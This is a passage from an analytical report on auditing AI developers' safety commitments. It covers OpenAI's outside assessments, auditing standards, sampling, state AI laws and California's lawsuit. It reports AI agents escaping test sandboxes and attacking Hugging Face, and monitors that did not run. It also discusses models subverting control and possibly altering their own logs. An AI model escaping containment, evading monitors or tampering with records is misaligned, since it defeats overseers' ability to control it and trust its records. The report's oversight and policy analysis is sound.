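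As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four agreements provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This fits OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which a year earlier defined third-party assessments as evaluations that support claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. METR's new assessment will include monitoring records, which could help show that OpenAI monitored its largest reinforcement learning run but can't support a claim that it monitored every run.

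Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's control.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

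WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on the list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule will probably deter frightened employees from contacting Apollo. Homewood and colleagues, by contrast, recommend private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, because employees who fear retaliation may keep quiet.

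Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A management representation normally adds to a reviewer's evidence, but here OpenAI can keep some evidence from the public by withholding one. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This right is valuable, but readers may still not learn what the employee said.

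Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the research teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

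Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have a grievance against the company, but they had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation and know how such work is done. Their complaint seems fair, since an employee would not normally need permission to speak to a colleague. The assessments could still find serious problems, and no law required OpenAI to arrange them.

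### The White House Accord

OpenAI linked the four agreements to a promise it had made in Washington, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

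1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
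4. An independent committee of the board, which oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

The quoted wording comes from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In the third layer, the companies promise an outside check of an operation claim. This goes further than any of OpenAI's four agreements, because an auditor who took the words seriously would have to look at the controls in use.

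But "as intended" presumably means as the company intended. If Northmere had intended to monitor only its largest runs, an auditor could find that the control operated as intended even though most runs went unmonitored. The four commitments do not refer to the companies' published safety frameworks, which would have given the auditor a firmer standard.

The commitments also set no dates for the outside assessment, no period for it to cover and no duty to publish the result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies agreed to meet to develop standards. An "auditor or evaluator" could be an accounting firm that spends six months on the logs or a small laboratory that tests one model for a week.

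OpenAI's agreements therefore only partly match the accord. They focus on alignment, and none is a review of the company's controls against biological or chemical threats, which the accord mentions by name.

### Accredited auditors or specialist evaluators

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) says the accord has a critical gap because it does not specify who may do the assessment. It also does not explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then give its own work a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. She thinks accreditation can help show that an assessor is competent and impartial.

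Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would gain if developers had to hire accredited assessors. Her argument still deserves an answer, because setting terms afresh for each review has given METR different rights each time. METR could disclose OpenAI's redactions in one report but not in another. Rules that applied to every reviewer would give a developer less room to bargain over such rights.

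The case for specialists is that an ordinary auditor may not know what to look for. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance work and low on AI expertise, while evaluators such as METR and Apollo have the expertise but no experience of compliance reviews. An accountant could match every run to a log without suspecting that a model had edited the log. Few auditors could make good use of the access METR wants for finding the causes of an incident. The Decoder reported that METR wants to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

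Desai accepts that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. For Northmere's duty to monitor every run, an accredited auditor should lead, because most of the work is matching lists and testing controls. A specialist should check whether the logs are trustworthy. If the review were about whether Northmere's models are dangerous, the specialist should lead it.

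### A scope paragraph for Northmere

Suppose Northmere hires both and gives them the access they ask for. The scope section of their report, which precedes any conclusion, might read:

> We examined whether Northmere Ltd and its research subsidiary met duty 14 of version 2 of Northmere's safety framework, which requires them to monitor every training run and test run of their frontier models. The review covers 1 January to 31 December and all frontier models, released or not. It includes runs on rented computers and runs that staff started outside the scheduling system, but excludes tests that contractors ran on their own computers. We built our own list of runs from computing and billing records and compared it with the monitoring records. We visited both data centres and interviewed 15 employees of our choice, with no managers present. A specialist checked whether the models could have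 altered the logs. Northmere had no usable logs for two hacking tests in August. Its managers told us in writing that the companies used no other computers for frontier models. We found nothing in suppliers' invoices to contradict this, but we could not verify it fully. We did not assess the framework's other duties, whether monitoring would detect every dangerous action, or whether the risk from Northmere's models is low. Northmere paid us a fixed fee that did not depend on our findings. It could redact confidential technical details but not our conclusions, and we were free to disclose any redaction that affected them. It removed only the names of two unreleased models.

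## Wording the auditor's conclusion

Most people who look up the auditor's report on Northmere will read only its conclusion. Accountants have standard wordings for conclusions, and a trained reader can tell from the wording roughly how much work the auditor did. But any reviewer can use the same wording, so a confident conclusion may be based on little work.

### Three kinds of engagement

The main international rules are in the *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard applies to assurance on almost anything except past financial information, including compliance with a safety framework. American accountants use attestation standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which also developed SOC 2. Both sets of rules have a higher and a lower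 level of assurance.

At the higher level, reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. At Northmere, this would mean learning how the monitoring works, identifying where it is most likely to fail, testing it across the year and following up anything that doesn't fit. The auditor then gives an opinion in positive form, such as the IAASB's example for compliance, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." The AICPA calls this engagement an examination, and Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* gives reasonable assurance as the objective of an examination.

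For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The auditor mostly asks questions and checks whether the figures make sense, but must do enough for the result to be meaningful and must look further if something suggests a material problem. The conclusion is worded negatively: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company failed to comply. The AICPA calls this a review. Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020) explains that the accountant in a review reports whether they are "aware of any material modifications that should be made".

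A weakness of the negative form is that an auditor who examines less will notice fewer problems. Two auditors could write the same sentence about Northmere, one after three weeks with the logs and the other after a few interviews. AICPA's *Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 22* (2020) therefore requires the report on a review to include an informative summary of the work. A reader should look at that summary before the conclusion.

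In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of steps agreed with the client and reports the findings without giving a conclusion. *AT Section 201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, rules out both an opinion and negative assurance in such a report. It also makes the people who agreed to the steps responsible for deciding whether those steps are enough.

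If Northmere had monitored all 1,200 runs, its auditor could have written one of these:

| Engagement | Main work | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Testing controls and records across the year | "In our opinion, Northmere complied, in all material respects, with duty 14." |
| Limited assurance | Questions and analysis, with more work on anything suspicious | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Northmere did not comply, in all material respects, with duty 14." |
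| Agreed-upon procedures | The agreed steps only | "We compared the list of 1,200 runs with the monitoring records and found a record for every run." |

The last of these may be more useful than limited assurance for a duty that an auditor can check by counting, because readers learn exactly what the auditor compared. But the client helps choose the steps and could leave out unfavorable runs, as with the scope of a review.

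The AICPA also bars American accountants from carrying out a review of compliance with laws, regulations, rules, contracts or grants. An accountant who wants to report on compliance with California's SB 53 must therefore do an examination or agreed-upon procedures. It is less clear whether a voluntary safety framework counts as "rules".

One report can also combine levels of assurance. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a set of model reports on companies' environmental and social disclosures, includes one with reasonable assurance on some of the information and limited assurance on the rest. Under the international rules, Northmere could ask for reasonable assurance on duty 14 and limited assurance on its other duties. The report would have to make clear which level applied to each duty.

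### What a sample supports

Northmere's auditor can match all 1,200 runs to monitoring records because a computer can compare the two lists. The auditor would test only a sample of runs to find out whether the software read the model's reasoning properly and whether staff dealt with the alerts, because checking a single run for these may take someone hours.

Suppose an auditor also samples the simple question of whether Northmere monitored each run. If the true rate of missed runs is p, each randomly chosen run has a probability of 1 − p of being fine, and n runs are all fine with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean sample, the auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound:

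p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of this table gives the chance of a clean sample at Northmere's actual rate of 1%.

| Runs sampled, with no misses found | 95% upper bound on the rate of missed runs | Chance of finding no misses if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 78% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 22% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |

Auditors often test between 25 and 60 instances of a procedure that runs many times a day. An honest auditor who sampled 60 of Northmere's runs would therefore miss the problem more than half the time.

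The formula assumes a very large number of runs, but this makes little difference here. With exactly 12 misses among 1,200 runs, a sample of 60 would contain no misses about 54% of the time. The auditor would need to sample 264 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

If all 60 sampled runs were monitored, the auditor may write, "We tested 60 runs chosen at random and found that Northmere had monitored all of them. We are 95% confident that fewer than 4.9% of its runs went unmonitored." The auditor should not claim that Northmere monitored every run, because the result is compatible with more than 50 unmonitored runs.

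Whether the sample supports an opinion depends on the failure rate the auditor chose to tolerate before starting. If that was 5%, a clean sample of 60 is just enough to conclude that the monitoring operated effectively. If the auditor finds one missed run among the 60, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 7.7%, and the auditor has to test more runs or give up that conclusion. No sample can establish a claim about "every" run, because the tolerable rate is then zero.

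Random sampling also treats all runs as equally important. A sample of 60 has only about a 10% chance of including either of the two unmonitored hacking tests, which matter more than the other ten misses combined. The auditor should check every test of dangerous capabilities and sample only the routine runs. The sample also has to come from a complete list of runs.

### Deciding what is material

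Both standard wordings contain the phrase "in all material respects", so the auditor can give a clean opinion despite small failures. Under ISAE 3000, an error is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people the report is for. To judge materiality, a financial auditor often starts with a sum of money, such as 5% of a company's pre-tax profit, but there is no equivalent for unmonitored runs.

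The auditor considers severity first. If Northmere had missed only ten routine runs, the auditor could reasonably have called them immaterial. The two tests of an unreleased model's hacking abilities would be hard to call immaterial, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during tests of this kind. A customer who knew about them might well think differently about Northmere.

The length of a failure matters separately from the number of runs it affects. Northmere's monitoring service failed for three days in March. If it had failed for three months and the company had started only nine runs in that time, the count would be the same, but the auditor would have learned that nobody at Northmere was checking whether the service worked.

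How often a problem occurs helps show whether its cause is still there. A single outage that leads to a repair is less worrying than a short outage every month, even if the total number of missed runs is the same.

The auditor also has to find out why the engineer started three runs outside the scheduling system. Forgetting the rule would be a lapse, but bypassing the system to avoid monitoring would be much more serious. Even one such run could be material if a manager deleted the logs to hide it, because the auditor could no longer trust Northmere's other records. The missing logs for the two hacking tests therefore need an explanation, even though Northmere disclosed them.

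Small deviations can be material together even if none is material alone. A test that finishes three days late, like one of the shortfalls Anthropic admitted in 2024, would rarely be material by itself, and neither would an alert that nobody answered overnight or a missing signature on a safeguards report. But if all three concerned the same model in the week before its release, nobody had properly checked that model. Auditors usually keep a running list of deviations and consider them together at the end, because they would miss this if they judged each one separately.

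The auditor should write these tests down before seeing the results and publish them with the report. Otherwise Northmere could argue afterward that whatever went wrong was immaterial, and readers could not tell whether the auditor had given in.

### Qualified and adverse conclusions

An auditor who finds a material failure has to modify the opinion. A qualified opinion is favourable apart from a stated exception. If the failure is pervasive, the auditor instead gives an adverse opinion, concluding that the company did not comply. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, defines pervasive effects on financial statements as those that are not confined to specific items, could represent a substantial proportion of the whole, or are fundamental to readers' understanding. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may disclaim an opinion, which means declining to give one.

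Northmere's 12 misses are material because of the two hacking tests, but they are not pervasive. They make up 1% of the runs and have two known causes. The auditor could write:

> **Qualified opinion.** Duty 14 required Northmere to monitor every training run and test run of its frontier models. Northmere did not monitor 12 of its 1,200 runs. Two of the 12 tested the hacking abilities of an unreleased model, and Northmere has no usable logs for those two runs. In our opinion, except for these 12 runs, Northmere complied, in all material respects, with duty 14 from 1 January to 31 December.

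PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires a qualified opinion on financial statements to include the word "except" or "exception". It bans phrases like "subject to" because they are "not clear or forceful enough". A reader could take "subject to the matters described below" to mean that some paperwork was outstanding.

The auditor can give an opinion despite the missing logs, because duty 14 covers only monitoring and the auditor already knows that Northmere failed to monitor the two tests. If Northmere had refused to hand over its billing records, the auditor could not have made a complete list of runs and might have had to disclaim an opinion on whether the company monitored them all.

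An adverse opinion would require a more serious failure. Suppose the monitoring service had failed in March and Northmere had carried on without it until August, leaving 500 runs unmonitored. The auditor would then write, "In our opinion, because of the failure described above, Northmere did not comply with duty 14." An "except for" opinion would be misleading because the exception would cover more than 40% of the runs.

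The American standard does not let Northmere avoid this by asking for an opinion on its own statement instead of its conduct. The statement accurately reports that the company missed 12 runs and did not fully comply, so an auditor could truthfully write that it is fair in all material respects, which sounds like a clean result. But according to CPA Academy, a training provider, a qualified or adverse opinion in an examination should address the subject matter, "even if the assertion acknowledges the misstatement", so the opinion would have to be about Northmere's monitoring.

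Auditors giving limited assurance use similar exceptions, as in "except for the 12 runs described above, nothing has come to our attention". Once they know about a material failure, they cannot use that wording without an exception, however little work they did to find the failure. Journal of Accountancy reported in 2025 that the AICPA's standards board had proposed letting accountants give a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer in a review when they could not get all the evidence they needed.

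### The Illinois audit clause

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, will require some developers to publish an auditor's findings. The audit requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

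Law firms such as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. The enacted text is narrower. The audit is "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which is headed "Frontier AI framework". This table shows what falls on each side of the line:

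| Inside the audit (Section 10) | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Writing, publishing and following a safety framework | Reporting critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours (Section 15) |
| Yearly review of the framework, and publishing the reasons for material changes | Filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying the state's fee (Section 18) |
| Transparency reports for new models | Protecting whistleblowers (Section 20) |
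| Sending the state summaries of risks from internal use | |
| Not making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | |

The drafters seem to have chosen the word "Section" deliberately. They used the broader term "this Act" in the same subsection, when they gave the auditor access to unredacted versions of materials that the developer published under it.

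The audit covers Section 10 only, though Section 17 offers some evidence for the law firms' reading. Section 17 lets a developer satisfy the Act through a federal regime if that regime's requirements are at least equivalent to the Act's and include audits of catastrophic risk assessments "and critical safety incident reporting". One could infer that the legislators thought their own audit covered incident reporting. But this evidence is indirect, because the clause is about something else, and it shouldn't outweigh the express words of the audit duty.

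An auditor could therefore find that a developer had substantially complied in a year when it reported an incident a month late or punished a whistleblower. However, the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor would have to check that the developer followed that part, but not whether it met the 72-hour deadline. The auditor should also read the developer's public statements about its compliance, since misleading statements fall under Section 10.

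The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied", describe any material deviations, give "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale", and recommend improvements. The Act does not define "substantially" or "material", so Northmere, if it were large enough, might pass because it monitored 99% of its runs or fail because of the two hacking tests. The words "any deviation" suggest that the auditor should explain smaller failures too, although a developer could argue that the phrase refers only to material deviations.

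A finding of substantial compliance would not fully protect the developer. The Act provides for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation by a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that clause does not include the word "substantially".

The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people with real power in charge of them. This is valuable because an auditor could find a perfect record of compliance and still criticise a control that depended on people's memory.

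The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may impose security rules, such as banning copying or requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models, so the auditor may have to negotiate for them. The auditor and developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.

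The Act does not specify whether audits must provide reasonable or limited assurance. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. Their reports on compliance come under the attestation standards. The Act also requires the lead auditor to sign the report, "certifying the results", which fits reasonable assurance better. Auditors should state which level they used.

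Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. This gives readers more than the summer pilot at OpenAI did, where METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions independently. Because the developer writes the summary and makes the redactions, the auditor's own list of deviations is the better place to start.

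### Verdicts under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU already requires yearly compliance audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), each company pays an independent auditor to assess its compliance with duties such as removing illegal content and assessing risks to society. The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance. For each duty, the auditor gives one of three conclusions:

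- Positive means that the company complied.
- Positive with comments means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks about the benchmarks the company used or recommends improvements that do not change the conclusion.
- Negative means that it did not comply.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the same scale, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. A platform that failed one duty out of 60 gets the same overall opinion as one that failed 40. Accountants would probably give a qualified opinion in the first case and an adverse one in the second. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to how well a platform complied, and a reader has to read the conclusions on individual duties.

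The middle category is too broad as well. An auditor might give "positive with comments" because of a small gap in the paperwork, or because the company measured its compliance against a benchmark that the auditor thought too easy. The second reason casts doubt on the "positive" part. On this scale, Northmere's auditor could give "positive with comments" if it considered the 12 missed runs immaterial, or "negative" if it didn't. Someone who read only the label would not know how many runs were missed.

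The benchmarks are a more basic problem. Many DSA duties depend on words like "reasonable" and "effective", which no long-established standard defines for a video platform. The company tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor may object to them or use others. This gives platforms some of the advantage that AI developers have when they write their own frameworks. An auditor who accepts a weak benchmark may correctly conclude that the company met it, even if the company did not meet the DSA duty.

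The DSA has a good follow-up mechanism. When the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The company then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative. Illinois requires recommendations but does not require developers to respond to them, so a developer could publish the same recommendation three years in a row without explaining why it had not acted.

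### AVERI's levels and the language of finance

Financial auditors assume that records can be wrong and that managers sometimes lie, but they don't usually have to worry that the thing they are auditing might notice the audit and change its behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a different scale. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

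One proposed scale, called AI Assurance Levels, runs from 1 to 4. Level 1 involves time-limited audits of particular systems with restricted access, similar to the outside testing that developers already arrange. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and take less on trust. At level 4, they would continuously verify the company's claims using methods meant to withstand deliberate deception, so that even countries that distrust each other could rely on the result in a treaty.

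This scale shows how far the conclusion depends on the developer's honesty, which the accountants' two levels leave implicit. Under ISAE 3000, Northmere's auditor might reach reasonable assurance without fully verifying the managers' written statement that they used no other computers. A government that suspected Northmere of hiding a data centre would want much more verification.

An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditors looked, not what they found, so one company could fail a level 3 audit while another passed a level 1 audit. Some readers will assume that a higher number means a safer company, and this mistake is easier to make because Anthropic also numbers its safeguards, as in its ASL-3 protections. Anyone who publishes an assurance level should therefore state the audit's result in the same sentence.

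A broader objection to giving AI reviews the vocabulary of financial audits is that a reader who sees "in our opinion, the company complied in all material respects" may assume the same system supports both. Financial auditors work with detailed outside rules, regulators inspect the auditors of public companies, and investors can sometimes sue. Nearly all of this is missing for AI safety frameworks.

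Accountants' standards support part of this objection. An auditor may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, and CPA Academy lists objectivity, relevance and measurability among the tests of suitability. Duty 14 passes, because two competent auditors with the same records would count the same 12 misses. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk probably fails unless someone first defines what is sufficient. An auditor who gave an opinion on it without that definition would be presenting a personal judgement about AI risk as an audit opinion.

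Auditors also lack experience with AI developers. Financial auditors have seen thousands of companies and have some idea how often a small control failure leads to a large error in the accounts, but nobody knows what rate of unmonitored runs is tolerable at an AI developer. The 5% in the sampling example comes from auditing habit, and no study has shown that it suits hacking tests.

The accounting profession adapts slowly. The AICPA is proposing separate sections of its attestation standards for sustainability information. These would take effect from June 2029, although accountants could adopt them earlier, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*. The standards have no comparable section for AI safety frameworks. The audit duty in Illinois begins in 2028, so the first auditors there will have to rely on general rules and their own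 judgement.

Even so, abandoning the established terms would probably make things worse, because reviewers would invent their own, and a phrase like "broadly aligned with the framework" has no agreed meaning. An accountant who gives "limited assurance" must at least do a meaningful amount of work and summarise it. Auditors should use the standard opinions for duties they can check by counting or testing, such as Northmere's duty to monitor every run. For duties that depend on judgement, they should report the steps they took and what they found, and give no opinion until better criteria exist.

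## How regulators and courts read the statements

Northmere has published its statement alongside the auditor's qualified opinion. The auditor compared the company's records with duty 14. A state attorney general reading both documents will also ask what readers understood from them and whether that was true. A company that satisfies its auditor can still mislead people in its press release. California can also penalise a company for breaking its framework, even if it misled no one.

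### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, from making such a statement about their "implementation of, or compliance with" their own frameworks. Neither ban is limited to formal documents, so a chief executive's statement in an interview could violate either one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer can meet the law's reporting duties through its system cards if they contain the required information, including what part any third-party evaluators played.

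The first ban covers statements about catastrophic risk, so a lie about a smaller danger may fall outside it. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The second ban has no such threshold. Northmere could break it by claiming to have monitored every run, even if all 12 missed runs were harmless, provided that the error was material.

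Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If an executive sincerely believed that Northmere had monitored every run but never asked for the list of runs, the statement would be in good faith but probably not reasonable, and the exception requires both. Legislators amended the bill to add this exception and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

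That maximum applies to each violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists failing to comply with one's own framework as a ground for the penalty, separate from making a banned statement. The good-faith exception applies only to statements.

This difference would have mattered in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that OpenAI called its own framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI could have argued that its claim of compliance was honest and reasonable, since its reading was coherent and it had explained that reading in the system card. But if a court had preferred the critics' reading, OpenAI would still have broken its framework, though its good faith might have reduced the penalty.

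SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

A ban on false statements also works only if someone detects them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments. The group advocates stronger rules, but its description is accurate. SB 53 requires no audit, so the attorney general has to rely largely on incidents, outside critics and employees, whom the law protects when they report certain violations.

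New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three states ban materially misleading statements about a developer's framework, but they differ in other ways:

| State | Position in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
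| Illinois (SB 315) | Became law in July 2026 | $1 million for a first violation | Yes, from 2028 |

The last column probably matters more than the penalties. From 2028, an Illinois prosecutor will be able to start by comparing an auditor's list of deviations with what the developer told the public.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has already sued OpenAI over its safety statements. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means it believes them but has not yet proved them. OpenAI has had no chance to answer them in court, and no judge or jury has tested them.

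The complaint's introduction paraphrases several assurances that the state calls misleading. This table sets them beside the state's account of what happened:

| Assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment |
| It robustly monitored its models | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
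| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models breaking out | The environment was flawed and exploitable |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments |

The first assurance looks the easiest to disprove, because "constant" allows no gaps and OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for reading models' reasoning did not run on the tests in question. "Appropriate" is much easier for the company to defend. But a court will look at OpenAI's exact words, and a qualifier such as "by default" could change what a reasonable reader would have understood. The facts may also be in dispute. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the company detected suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, the day before it connected the activity with Hugging Face.

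The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". To prove this, it will have to identify a policy and show that OpenAI breached it. That may be difficult if the state relies on the Preparedness Framework, which did not require OpenAI to monitor every test. A breach would be easier to prove under a stricter, unpublished internal rule.

The suit brings two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance. Neither is brought under SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter to the first claim, because a practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

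The older law has advantages for a prosecutor. The state does not have to show that a statement concerned a catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face attack came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the "fraudulent" part of the law, the state also does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, only that members of the public were likely to be deceived.

*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the state is asking for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. In an earlier case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted misleading communications to doctors and patients one by one, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation. The state is also asking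 the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said. The state argues that unsafe testing endangered a considerable number of people and that this harm outweighs the tests' social value. The state could therefore lose every claim based on OpenAI's safety statements and still win the order it wants. If it won on nuisance alone, other developers would learn little about how to word a compliance claim.

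OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems also broke into places they should not have, so his objection to the state singling out OpenAI is fair, but it is no defence to a claim that OpenAI's own assurances were false. OpenAI's later conduct is not a defence either, though it could affect the remedy.

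In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR noted that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state complains that OpenAI has otherwise withheld detail, answering subpoenas largely with published material and redacted messages. Bonta's office began its formal investigation before the suit, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported, so the two sides had already been arguing about access to evidence.

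No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported the filing. About a week later, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentioned neither a ruling nor a formal answer from the company.

Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, had drawn up a broader case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants and seeks an injunction, not money. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property themselves, so the nonprofits may have to defend their right to sue before a court considers what the developers said.

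### What an outside review is worth in court

A developer facing such a suit will want to show the judge its audit report. American courts have long treated this kind of evidence as relevant but not decisive. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug operators did not supply radios at the time, but the court still found the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, an auditor's finding that Northmere followed its framework would help the company argue that it took reasonable care, but a jury could decide that a careful developer would have done more than the framework required.

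The scope of the review also limits its use. Northmere's auditor examined monitoring, so if a thief stole the company's model weights, the audit report would contain no evidence on whether the company had protected them properly.

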